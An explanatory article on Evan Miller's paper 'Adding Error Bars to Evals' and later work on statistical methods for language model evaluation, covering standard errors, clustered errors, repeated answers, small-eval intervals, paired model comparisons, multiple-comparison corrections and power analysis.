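# Adding Error Bars to Evals: Evan Miller's statistical approach to language model evaluation

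## What the paper argues and what its error bars measure

A language model evaluation, or eval, is a set of questions or tasks. An evaluator scores the model's answers and averages the scores. The eval called MATH has 5,000 competition mathematics problems, and HumanEval has 164 short programming tasks in Python. When a company releases a model, it usually prints the average scores in a table beside those of rival models, with the highest number in each row in bold. The bold type doesn't show whether the ranking would hold up on other questions of the same kind.

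Evan Miller of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, took up this problem in a short paper dated November 4, 2024, and Anthropic published a companion post for a wider readership. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argues that an eval is an experiment, and that the people who run evals have largely ignored what other sciences know about planning and analyzing experiments. The paper makes five recommendations:

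1. Compute a standard error for each average score, using the Central Limit Theorem.
2. Where questions come in related groups, compute clustered standard errors.
3. Reduce noise by having the model answer each question several times, or by working from the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.
4. When comparing two models, analyze the differences question by question instead of comparing the two averages.
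5. Use power analysis to find out whether an eval has enough questions to test the hypothesis at hand.

Miller acknowledges that none of these statistics are new. He had been giving similar advice for years to people who run A/B tests, in which a website shows two versions of a page to different visitors and compares the results. *How Not To Run an A/B Test* (Miller, 2010) warned against checking a running test and stopping at the first significant result. Someone who checks after every visitor, up to 150 visitors, will find a "significant" difference between two identical pages 26.1% of the time, instead of the nominal 5%. Miller recommended fixing the sample size in advance.

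Researchers in language processing had already given their colleagues similar advice. Dror and colleagues published a guide to significance testing in 2018, after finding that many papers skipped the tests or misused them. Card and colleagues showed in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) that many experiments were too small to detect the improvements they were meant to find. Madaan and colleagues measured how much scores vary with factors such as the random seed used in training, in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024). Miller cites the last two papers. Few researchers followed this advice. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles presenting benchmarks (another word for evals) in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), and only 16% of those articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey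 of evaluation failures.

Miller opens with an invented case in which someone must choose between two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, for work that relies on coding and mathematics. One of the evals used to compare them, MGSM, consists of grade-school mathematics problems in several languages.

| Eval | Questions | Galleon | Dreadnought | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 65.5% | 63.0% | +2.5 |
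| HumanEval | 164 | 83.6% | 86.7% | −3.1 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 75.3% | 78.0% | −2.7 |

(The paper's opening table has 87.7% for Dreadnought on HumanEval. That is a misprint, since the printed difference and a later table both require 86.7%.)

Dreadnought beats Galleon on two of the three evals, by slightly wider margins than Galleon's lead on the third, MATH. But Dreadnought's lead on HumanEval comes to about five programming tasks, while Galleon's lead on MATH comes to 125 problems, so Dreadnought may not be the better choice.

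### From a set of questions to an error bar

To account for chance in eval scores, Miller assumes that an eval's questions are drawn at random from an unlimited, unseen set of similar questions, called the super-population. The eval score is then an estimate of μ, the average score the model would get over that whole set, which Miller treats as the model's underlying skill.

The model's score on question i is s_i = x_i + ε_i, where x_i is the average score it would get on that question over infinitely many attempts and ε_i is the random deviation of a single attempt from that average. Chance therefore affects both which questions are in the eval and how the model answers them.

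The standard error follows in two steps. If the n questions are independent draws, the variances of their scores add up, so the total score has variance n × Var(s). The average is the total divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². That leaves a variance of Var(s)/n for the average, and the square root is the standard error:

SE = √(Var(s)/n)

An analyst estimates Var(s) from the scores themselves, by summing their squared distances from the average and dividing by n − 1. When every answer is simply right or wrong, the formula gets shorter. A score of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so with a share p of right answers the mean of the squares is also p, and the variance is p − p²:

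SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

By the Central Limit Theorem, the average of many independent scores with finite variance closely follows a bell curve, even if the individual scores do not. In a bell curve, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard errors of the center, so the 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If researchers repeatedly drew new sets of questions and computed intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

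Galleon scores 65.5% on the 5,000 MATH problems, so the variance is 0.655 × 0.345, or about 0.226. Dividing by 5,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0067, or 0.67 percentage points. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives 1.3 points, so the interval runs from 64.2% to 66.8%. HumanEval has only 164 tasks, and the same arithmetic gives Galleon a standard error of 2.9 points and an interval from 77.9% to 89.3%. Miller's table, which uses invented data, lists that standard error as 3.2 points, slightly more than the formula gives. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving an error bar takes four times as many questions.

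Miller suggests printing the standard error in parentheses beneath each score, as other sciences do, along with the number of questions. This works well in a table but less well in a chart. Ian Arawjo of the Université de Montréal points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that a bar extending one standard error either side of a score has only about a 68% chance of containing the true value, though readers tend to think it's nearly certain to. A chart should show a clearly labeled 95% interval, which is roughly twice as wide.

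Many evaluators get their standard errors by bootstrapping instead. They draw a new set of n questions at random from the eval, allowing repeats, compute the average, repeat this many times, and measure how much the averages vary. Miller considers this unnecessary for most evals. When an eval has many questions and its scores have finite variance, the central limit theorem already gives the standard error in a one-line formula, and bootstrapping is useful only when the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. An ordinary bootstrap doesn't correct for related groups of questions either, because it too treats the questions as independent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, advise against the one-line formula for evals with fewer than a few hundred questions, where its intervals tend to be too narrow.

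### The intervals in the Llama 3 report

Miller names one recent exception to the general practice of reporting eval scores without error bars. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives 95% confidence intervals for many of its scores, but Miller finds two faults in them.

Meta used the right/wrong formula throughout, even for evals that give partial credit, such as those scored with F1, which measures the overlap in words between an answer and the reference answer and can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A fraction is larger than its own square, so partial-credit scores with an average of p always have a variance below p(1 − p), and the formula makes the interval too wide. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, their variance would be 1/12, but the right/wrong formula would give 1/4, and the interval would be about 1.7 times as wide as it should be. Inspect, an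 open-source evaluation framework from the UK's AI Safety Institute, avoids this problem by using the general formula.

The other fault makes intervals too narrow. Reading-comprehension evals ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several of them, but Meta treated the questions as independent. On an eval with both grouped questions and partial credit, one error narrows the interval and the other widens it, and a reader cannot tell from the printed interval which error is larger.

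Meta's tables also show that the formula can give implausible intervals on very short exams. Llama 3 405B's score on the quantitative part of the GMAT, the business school admission test, is 96.0 ± 7.7, an interval that extends past 100%. On AP Biology, a US high school exam, several models have 100.0 ± 0.0, because p(1 − p) is zero when p is 1. A weaker model's interval on that exam implies that it had only about 24 questions, too few for a perfect score to show that a model would never miss one.

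Even with error bars, Meta put the top HumanEval score in bold, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 92.0 ± 4.2. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.2 ± 4.5 and the largest Llama 3 scored 89.0 ± 4.8. The gap between first and second place is three programming tasks. Nothing in that row justifies singling out a winner, although overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equal, particularly when both answered the same questions.

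### A sample of what?

All of this depends on treating an eval's questions as a random draw from a super-population, but hardly anyone builds an eval by random sampling. OpenAI's researchers wrote HumanEval's 164 tasks by hand. Bean and colleagues found that 7.0% of the articles they reviewed relied exclusively on random sampling. In 12.3%, all the questions came from datasets that were easy to get, and in another 27.0%, some of them did. In 46.2%, the method included filtering a larger pool by set rules.

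An analyst can still apply Miller's formula to a hand-picked eval, but the super-population is then only the questions that the same people might have produced by the same methods. The interval measures sampling error within that set and does not account for bias in the method. For example, if the designers kept only questions that an older model had answered wrongly, the score would misestimate performance on ordinary questions by an unknown amount. Adding more questions chosen the same way would narrow the interval without correcting that bias.

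Another objection is that some people have no interest in a wider population of questions. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, includes in this group anyone who reports performance on a fixed, published eval or compares two models on the same problems. If they repeated the test, they would use the same questions, so differences in difficulty between questions add no noise to the result. In Ye's extreme case, a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, so it scores exactly 50% on every run. With 1,000 problems, the standard formula would still give an interval of 3.1 points either side of that score.

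For example, medical reviewers use language models to decide which published abstracts belong in a systematic review. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a set of recommendations for judging such models, points out that once a model has classified every abstract for a given review, the evaluator has the complete population and no sample to generalize from. An interval becomes important when the evaluator checks a random subset and must decide whether to trust the model with the rest. This is one of the few settings where evaluators actually draw their sample at random.

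In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (report AI 800-3), in which Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) name the two targets. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across all questions like them. The researchers tested 22 leading models on three evals: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages).

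Their finding about the simple formula follows from the two ways chance enters a score. The variance of an average splits into two parts:

Var(average) = (data variance + prediction variance)/n

Data variance comes from which questions were drawn, and prediction variance comes from variation in the model's answers to the same question. The error bar for generalized accuracy should include both. The simple formula gives valid intervals for it because the observed scores already reflect both kinds of variance. The same intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy, where the questions are fixed and only prediction variance counts.

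How much too wide depends on the eval. Miller uses a convenient illustration in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Data variance is then 1/12 and prediction variance 1/6. With 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond, the correct standard errors are:

| Target | One answer per question | Ten answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 2.9 points | 0.9 points |
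| Generalized accuracy | 3.6 points | 2.2 points |

Collecting more answers per question pushes the first row toward zero. The second row cannot fall below 2.1 points, because an evaluator learns nothing about questions outside the eval by repeating the ones in it. The evaluator also needs repeated answers to estimate the first row, since a single right or wrong answer does not show how often the model would have answered differently.

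Evaluators who repeat their runs can still get the error bar wrong if they pool all 1,980 answers and treat each as an independent question. The formula then gives an error bar of 1.1 points, which is too wide for the fixed set and about half what it should be for new questions. Ye cites a 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues that found this pattern in code evaluation, where pooled intervals were about twice as wide as they should be for the fixed problems and about half as wide as they should be for new ones.

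NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of AI 800-3, leaves the choice of target to the evaluator and asks that the evaluator state it. The choice can change the conclusion, since two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A company that presents a score as evidence that its model is good at mathematics is making a claim about questions beyond the test, so Miller's wider interval is the right one. The narrower interval is enough for someone who claims only that one model beat another on these particular questions.

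To estimate generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues also propose the generalized linear mixed model, which is long established in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In its usual form, the analyst models the log-odds of a correct answer as the language model's ability plus a term for the question's difficulty, and assumes that the difficulties follow a particular distribution, typically a bell curve. On GPQA-Diamond, this method produced much the same scores as simple averaging, with narrower intervals.

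It also gave the evaluators information that an average leaves out. Chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little to do with how hard the questions were for the models. On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent when given the same question again, but their success varied more from one question to the next.

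The narrower intervals are reliable only if the extra assumptions are roughly right. NIST says that the method works when the model is "well specified", and that it offers some ways to check this. But a mixed model still treats the questions as draws from a wider population, so an unrepresentative selection will bias its estimates just as it biases a plain average.

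## The error bar on one model's score

### Questions that come in groups

The simple formula, √(Var(s)/n), assumes that each question is drawn independently. But in DROP, a reading-comprehension eval, 9,622 questions share 588 passages, so each passage brings in about 16 questions. MGSM has 250 math problems, each in ten languages. Miller calls each group of related questions a cluster and borrows a correction for it from the social sciences, where researchers who survey whole villages or school classes face the same problem.

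The variance of a total is the sum of the variances of its parts, plus the covariances between them. Independent questions have zero covariance, so the simple formula leaves those terms out. Two questions about the same passage may well have some, and the clustered standard error puts it back:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

SE is the simple standard error, s_ic is the score on question i in cluster c, and s̄ is the average score over the whole eval. The triple sum covers every pair of different questions within the same cluster. It leaves out pairs from different clusters because the clusters are drawn independently.

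Suppose a model averages 80%. A pair of questions adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the sum if the model gets both right, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if it gets both wrong, and −0.16 if it gets only one right. If the two answers were independent, 64% of pairs would be both right, 4% both wrong and 32% split. The contributions would cancel exactly, and the clustered standard error would equal the simple one. If misreading a passage tends to spoil several answers, more than 4% of pairs are both wrong and the sum is positive. In the extreme case, the model gets all the questions in a cluster right or all of them wrong, so every question after the first is redundant. If the clusters are the same size, the standard error is then the same as for an eval with one question per cluster.

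An easier way to compute the clustered standard error is to subtract the average from every score, add up the differences within each cluster, square each cluster's total, sum the squares, divide by n² and take the square root.

Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three evals. The third, RACE-H, also tests reading comprehension. The last column below shows how many independent questions would give the same precision. This is n divided by the square of the ratio between the two standard errors, because a standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions.

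| Eval | Questions | Clusters | Simple SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,040 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,850 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

Correcting for clustering widens the 95% interval on DROP from 0.9 points either side of the score to 2.6. The correction barely matters on RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage. Ten translations of an MGSM problem give about as much information as three independent problems, so a model that solves a problem in one language must fairly often miss it in another. Miller recommends printing the number of clusters beside the number of questions, which at least warns the reader that 9,622 questions may be equivalent to fewer independent ones.

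Some scores aren't averages. F1, used in classification, is a ratio computed from the counts of hits, misses and false alarms over the whole test. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) extended the cluster correction to such scores in *Beyond Point Estimates*. They estimate how much the share of each kind of outcome varies between clusters, then use the slope of the score with respect to those shares to calculate how much the score varies as a result. In their simulations, these intervals contained the true score about as often as intended, while intervals that ignored the clusters were too narrow.

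Both versions of the correction need many clusters. With only one cluster, the remainders add up to zero by definition, so the clustered standard error is zero even though the evaluator has tested the model on only one passage.

### Several answers to each question

An evaluator can also make the error bar smaller. If the model answers each question K times and the evaluator averages those answers, prediction variance shrinks and data variance stays the same:

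Var(average) = (data variance + prediction variance/K)/n

In Miller's example, the chance of answering a question correctly, x, is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The data variance is then 1/12 and the prediction variance, the average of x − x², is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. With K answers per question, the total variance falls to (1 + 2/K)/3 of its value with one answer.

| Answers per question | Variance left | Standard error left |
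|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 82% |
| 4 | 50% | 71% |
| 6 | 44% | 67% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% |
| No limit | 33% | 58% |

The second answer removes a third of the original variance, and all further answers together can remove only another third of it. Miller recommends raising K until the prediction variance divided by K is small compared with the data variance.

The formula also shows that adding new questions reduces the variance more than repeating the same ones. In this example, answering each question four times halves the variance, whereas answering four times as many questions once each would cut it to a quarter with the same total number of answers. Repetition makes sense when the evaluator has run out of questions, as is usual with a published eval.

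Ten answers to the same question form a cluster, so pooling all the answers in the simple formula gives the wrong standard error. The evaluator can use the clustered formula or, more simply, average the scores for each question and compute the standard error from those averages. Both methods give the same result.

For some evals, a single pass through the model can remove as much variance as sampling unlimited answers to each question would. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If a multiple-choice prompt makes the model answer with a single letter, the evaluator can use the probability of the correct letter as the score. A model that gives the correct letter a 70% probability scores 0.7, whereas a sampled answer would score 1 seven times out of ten and 0 otherwise. This eliminates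 the prediction variance, which in the example above reduces the total variance by the full two thirds.

Miller limits this method to evals in which the model answers without a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. That restriction now excludes much of what evaluators want to measure. When a model reasons first, the probability of each letter depends on that reasoning, which might differ on another attempt. To get the exact probability of a right answer, the evaluator would have to sum over every chain of thought the model could have produced. Reading the probabilities after one chain of thought removes only the randomness in the final step. The same problem applies to agentic evals, in which a model works through a task in many steps with tools. Of the two methods, only repeated answers can be used for these evals.

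### Why lowering the temperature doesn't help

Miller advises against changing a model's temperature to reduce noise. This setting controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one.

If a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions of a true/false eval, setting the temperature to zero turns every probability above one half into 1 and every probability below it into 0. This removes the prediction variance but triples the data variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total variance is 1/4 at either setting, so the evaluator gains nothing. The evaluator also loses the option of bringing the variance down toward 1/12 with repeated answers, which works at the normal temperature but not at zero.

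Setting the temperature to zero may also change the score. If the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from one third to 1, its average is 66.7% at the normal temperature and 75% at zero, since three quarters of the range lies above one half. Data variance rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. An evaluator who wants to know how the model performs at temperature zero should still test it at that setting.

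### Evals with few questions

All these formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which Miller invokes for evals with many questions. Many recent evals are small because good questions are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues note that one sitting of AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 15 problems, and that MLE-bench has 75 machine-learning competitions. FrontierMath has around 300 problems by professional mathematicians, but they fall into 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Reporting the parts of any large eval separately can likewise turn it into several small ones.

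Bowyer and colleagues tested the standard formula on small evals by simulating evals with known true accuracies. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, and for each one generated 200 evals at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 evals. They then measured each method's coverage, which is the proportion of its intervals that contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the standard formula's 95% intervals had only 92.5% coverage.

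The problem comes from using the observed score to estimate the variance. When a model gets 20 questions out of 20 right, the estimated variance is zero, so the interval has zero width, as it does for the perfect AP Biology scores in Meta's Llama 3 report. Bootstrapping gives the same result, because every new sample from 20 right answers also contains only right answers. Bowyer and colleagues found zero-width intervals in real results on a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-problem AIME exam. They also found intervals that extended past 100%.

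The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids both faults. It contains every true accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is the one that the true accuracy would produce. Solving for those accuracies gives

( p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For a perfect score, the lower end of the interval simplifies to n/(n + z²). With 20 questions, that is 20/23.84, so the interval runs from about 84% to 100%. This is sensible because a model with a true accuracy of 84% would get all 20 right about 3% of the time.

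A Bayesian interval gives nearly the same range. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each accuracy is before the test, and updates it with the results. If all accuracies start out equally plausible, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + right answers, 1 + wrong answers). After 20 right answers and no wrong ones, its middle 95% runs from 83.9% to 99.9%. Given the prior, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying in that range. Many people wrongly interpret an ordinary confidence interval this way.

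In the simulations, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals both had about the right coverage at every eval size. The test favored the Bayesian method, because the researchers drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior. They therefore repeated the experiment with accuracies clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide, and so too cautious, on very small evals, but this error shrank as the number of questions grew.

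Bowyer and colleagues accept that the standard formula works for evals with thousands of questions, and Miller never recommended it for evals with 20. The two sides disagree about whether evaluators usually work with large or small evals. Bowyer and colleagues decline to set a minimum number of questions for the formula, and argue that evaluators might as well always use methods that do no worse on large evals. This is hard to dispute for a single right-or-wrong score, since the Wilson interval takes one line of code.

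Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, supplies a broader test. The paper introduces evalstats, a Python package that chooses a statistical method to suit the data, and reports the simulations behind its choices. Arawjo simulated right-or-wrong evals with twelve true accuracies from 2% to 98%, and also drew small random subsets from the results of large real evals. Coverage of the 95% intervals was as follows:

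| Questions | Standard formula, simulated | Bootstrap, simulated | Wilson, simulated | Standard formula, real evals | Wilson, real evals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 69.4% | 95.6% | 84.9% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 79.7% | 95.9% | 90.7% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 87.8% | 95.2% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 94.6% | 94.9% | 96.2% |

The standard formula did worse in the simulations because seven of the twelve accuracies tested were at most 10% or at least 90%, where it is least reliable. On subsets of real evals, it was close to correct by 100 questions. An evaluator with 100 questions can therefore use it with little risk when the score is 60%, but should use another method when the score is 97%.

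Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 questions, where they were almost always too narrow. One smoothed variant avoided this problem on partial-credit scores, but its intervals were wider than necessary. For such scores, evalstats computes the interval on the log-odds scale and converts it back, so it cannot extend below 0 or above 1. The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 questions.

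### Small evals with repeats, groups or levels

Competition mathematics evaluations often use few questions and collect many answers to each. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes Bayesian intervals for this case, using a formula that also handles graded answers, and recommends collecting more answers until the interval is as narrow as the evaluator wants. This can work only for benchmark accuracy. If difficulty is spread evenly, as in Miller's example, 15 problems leave a standard error of at least 7.5 points for generalized accuracy, however many times the model answers each one.

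Clusters are harder to handle in a small eval. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small evals with grouped questions, both the simple formula and Miller's clustered one fell short of their intended coverage. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each cluster reached it. They fitted this model by drawing 10,000 candidate values for the overall accuracy and the similarity within clusters, and giving more weight to candidates that made the observed results more probable. The result is encouraging but somewhat circular. The researchers varied the overall accuracy in their checks, but the simulated clusters always differed in the way the model assumes, and real passages may not.

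Arawjo found that a related method of theirs, which compares two models on the same questions, deteriorated beyond about 125 questions. An older formula, published by Bonett and Price in 2012, had better coverage in the worst cases and ran much faster. The paired method probably deteriorates because, like the clustered method, it draws its 10,000 candidates from the prior without using the data. With more data, fewer candidates fit, and the interval comes to depend on a handful of them. The clustered method may have the same problem, so it's worth checking for when using that method on a larger eval. The single-score Bayesian interval has an exact formula and doesn't depend on such draws.

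Agentic evals can have all these difficulties at once. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* post, solving a single task can cost hundreds of dollars in computation, so evaluators run few tasks, and those tasks belong to subdomains within domains. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a method and software package that they say remains reliable with fewer than 20 data points per eval. The method is Bayesian and related to the mixed models that Keller and colleagues tested at NIST. The log-odds of success has a term for each level, such as the domain and the subdomain, and the terms at one level come from a shared distribution whose width the analyst estimates from the data.

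Statisticians call the result partial pooling. If a model does about equally well in most domains, the shared distribution is narrow, and a surprising estimate from a domain with only five tasks moves a long way toward the common average, while an estimate from a domain with 200 tasks hardly moves. The method can also allow for tasks that a model nearly always or never solves, by letting the chance of success vary from task to task. Many tasks in GAIA, an eval of general-purpose assistants, were like that, and this version fitted the results better than one without the variation.

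A 2026 follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared this approach with simple intervals, an ordinary bootstrap and a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. On an agentic eval, the approach's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's. Stability is useful when every task is expensive, but it doesn't prove that the estimates are correct, since a strong prior also makes estimates stable. The method also takes more skill, because the analyst has to choose priors, run a sampling algorithm and check that it has converged.

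Luettgau and colleagues are particularly concerned with safety thresholds. They imagine a developer who considers a model worrying if it scores above 25% on some eval, and ask whether 24.9% should count as harmless and 25.1% as dangerous. With 20 tasks, the uncertainty is far larger than the difference between those scores. A model that solves five of them scores 25%, and its Wilson interval runs from 11% to 47%. Partial pooling can narrow that range by using results from related tasks, provided that success on those tasks helps predict success on these.

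## Comparing two models and choosing the number of questions

A score on an eval says little until it stands beside another model's score. If two models answered separate sets of questions, the errors in their averages are independent, so the variances add:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

An analyst can compute a z-score from two published scores and their standard errors by dividing the gap between the scores by the gap's standard error. The gap is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below -1.96, or equivalently, if the gap's 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

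Checking whether two error bars overlap is a stricter test than testing the difference between the scores, because two equally long bars separate only when z reaches about 2.8. On MATH, Galleon's interval runs from 64.2% to 66.8% and Dreadnought's from 61.7% to 64.3%. The intervals overlap slightly, but z is 2.6 and the difference is significant. This is why Arawjo's package evalstats reports intervals for the differences between models.

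### The gain from sharing questions

Two models usually answer the same questions, and the formula above wastes that information. In a paired comparison, the analyst subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question and treats the differences as the data:

SE_paired = √(Var(s_A − s_B)/n), where Var(s_A − s_B) = Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2Cov(s_A, s_B)

The covariance is positive when the two models tend to do poorly on the same questions. A sample of unusually hard questions then lowers both scores, and most of that effect cancels in the difference. The randomness in the models' answers doesn't cancel, because it is independent between the two models.

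Miller illustrates the effect of pairing with two models whose scores are next-token probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5. Each model's scores have a variance of 1/12, so the variance of the difference is 1/6 without pairing. The covariance is 0.5 × 1/12, or 1/24, and subtracting it twice leaves 1/12, half the unpaired figure. The paper gives 1/9, a reduction of one third, but that would require a correlation of one third. In general, if two models have equal variances and a correlation of ρ, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − ρ.

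Pairing reduces variance by a smaller proportion when each model gives one sampled answer per question. In the same example, each model's variance rises to 1/4 while the covariance stays at 1/24, so pairing cuts the variance of the score difference only from 1/2 to 5/12. Pairing reduces noise from the questions and averaging repeated answers reduces noise from the models, so each helps more when used with the other.

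For right-or-wrong answers, the difference between the two models' scores on each question is 1, 0 or −1, and it is 0 when both are right or both are wrong. The standard error of the mean difference therefore depends almost entirely on how often only one model is right. It is close to √(d/n), where d is the share of questions that only one model gets right and n is the number of questions.

### Galleon or Dreadnought?

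In Miller's invented results, the correlation between the two models' scores is 0.50 on MATH, 0.64 on HumanEval and 0.37 on MGSM. Those correlations and the formulas above give the following standard errors, in percentage points. The paired standard error for MGSM also accounts for its clusters of ten translations.

| Eval | Galleon minus Dreadnought | Unpaired SE, no clusters | Paired SE | 95% interval, paired |
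|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | +2.5 | 0.96 | 0.68 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval | −3.1 | 3.9 | 2.4 | −7.7 to +1.5 |
| MGSM | −2.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Galleon's lead on MATH is significant, and neither of Dreadnought's leads is. (The paper prints 2.1 for the paired HumanEval error, which does not follow from its own inputs. They give 2.4, or 2.6 if one starts from its printed single-model errors. The verdict is the same with any of these.)

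MGSM is the eval where the choice of formula changes the answer. With the simple unpaired error of 1.2 points, z is 2.3 and Dreadnought appears to win. Pairing alone would make the problem worse by shrinking the error to about 0.95. Accounting for the translations as well raises the error to 1.7 and lowers z to 1.6.

On HumanEval, a correlation of 0.64 means the models disagreed on about 15 of the 164 tasks. Dreadnought solved about ten of those and Galleon about five. Fifteen tosses of a fair coin produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time.

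Miller concludes that a careful analyst would tend to reverse the first impression and prefer Galleon. That conclusion is a little too strong for someone buying a coding model. A gap that isn't statistically significant does not show that two models are equal, and the HumanEval interval is compatible with a Dreadnought lead of more than seven points. The MATH result is good evidence about mathematics, but HumanEval's 164 tasks are too few to settle which model is better at coding.

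The paper also doesn't combine the three results. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, suggests adding the z-scores from several evals and dividing by the square root of the number of evals. For Galleon this gives (3.7 − 1.3 − 1.6)/√3, or about 0.5, so there is no overall winner if the evals count equally. If every question counts equally, MATH has the most weight and the combined z-score is 1.9, just short of significance. The buyer has to decide how much each eval matters before looking at the results.

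### Testing many differences at once

An analyst who tests three evals at the 5% level has about a 14% chance of at least one false positive if the models are equal on all three. Miller does not correct for this. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the three results would need a p-value (the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the models were equal) below 1.7%. Galleon's lead on MATH has a p-value of about 0.02%, well below that threshold.

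The chance of finding a false difference grows quickly with the number of models, since ten models make 45 pairs. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs without a correction produced at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations. Bonferroni's correction reduced this to 4%.

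Mandujano Reyes then compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice eval covering 14 subjects. The best and worst models were 5.3 points apart. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correcting for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards. One of those three was borderline, since a mixed model fitted to the same answers gave it a p-value of 0.0034, just above the cutoff of 0.0033. Mandujano Reyes recommends first running a single test of whether the models differ at all, and comparing pairs only if they do.

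Arawjo considers the Bonferroni correction too strict for evals, because comparisons on shared questions depend heavily on one another. The evalstats package instead widens all the pairwise intervals together and places models it cannot tell apart in bands of tied ranks. Any correction has to cover every comparison made, including those left out of the published table. The Python library *evalci* (2026) enforces this by running all the pairwise tests and correcting across the full set.

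### How many questions an eval needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. Evaluators usually aim for 80% power with a 5% false-positive rate. At that rate, a measured gap is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Measured gaps follow a bell curve centered on the true difference, and 80% of them fall above the point 0.84 standard errors below the center. The smallest true difference that the test can detect with 80% power, called the minimum detectable effect, is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.

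Writing out the standard error and solving for the number of questions gives Miller's formula:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

- z_α/2 is 1.96 for a false-positive rate α of 5%, and z_β is 0.84 for a probability β of 20% of missing a real difference.
- ω² is the data variance of the difference, Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B). It is small when one model's advantage is about the same on every question.
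- σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' prediction variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers each model gives per question.
- δ is the true difference that the evaluator wants to detect.

In Miller's main example, ω² is 1/9, there is no prediction variance, and the evaluator wants to detect a difference of 3 points. This requires 2.80² × (1/9)/0.03², or about 969 questions. Because δ is squared, detecting a 1-point difference takes nine times as many, about 8,700. Miller's ω² again corresponds to a correlation of one third. At the stated correlation of 0.5, ω² would be 1/12, and 727 questions would be enough to detect the 3-point difference.

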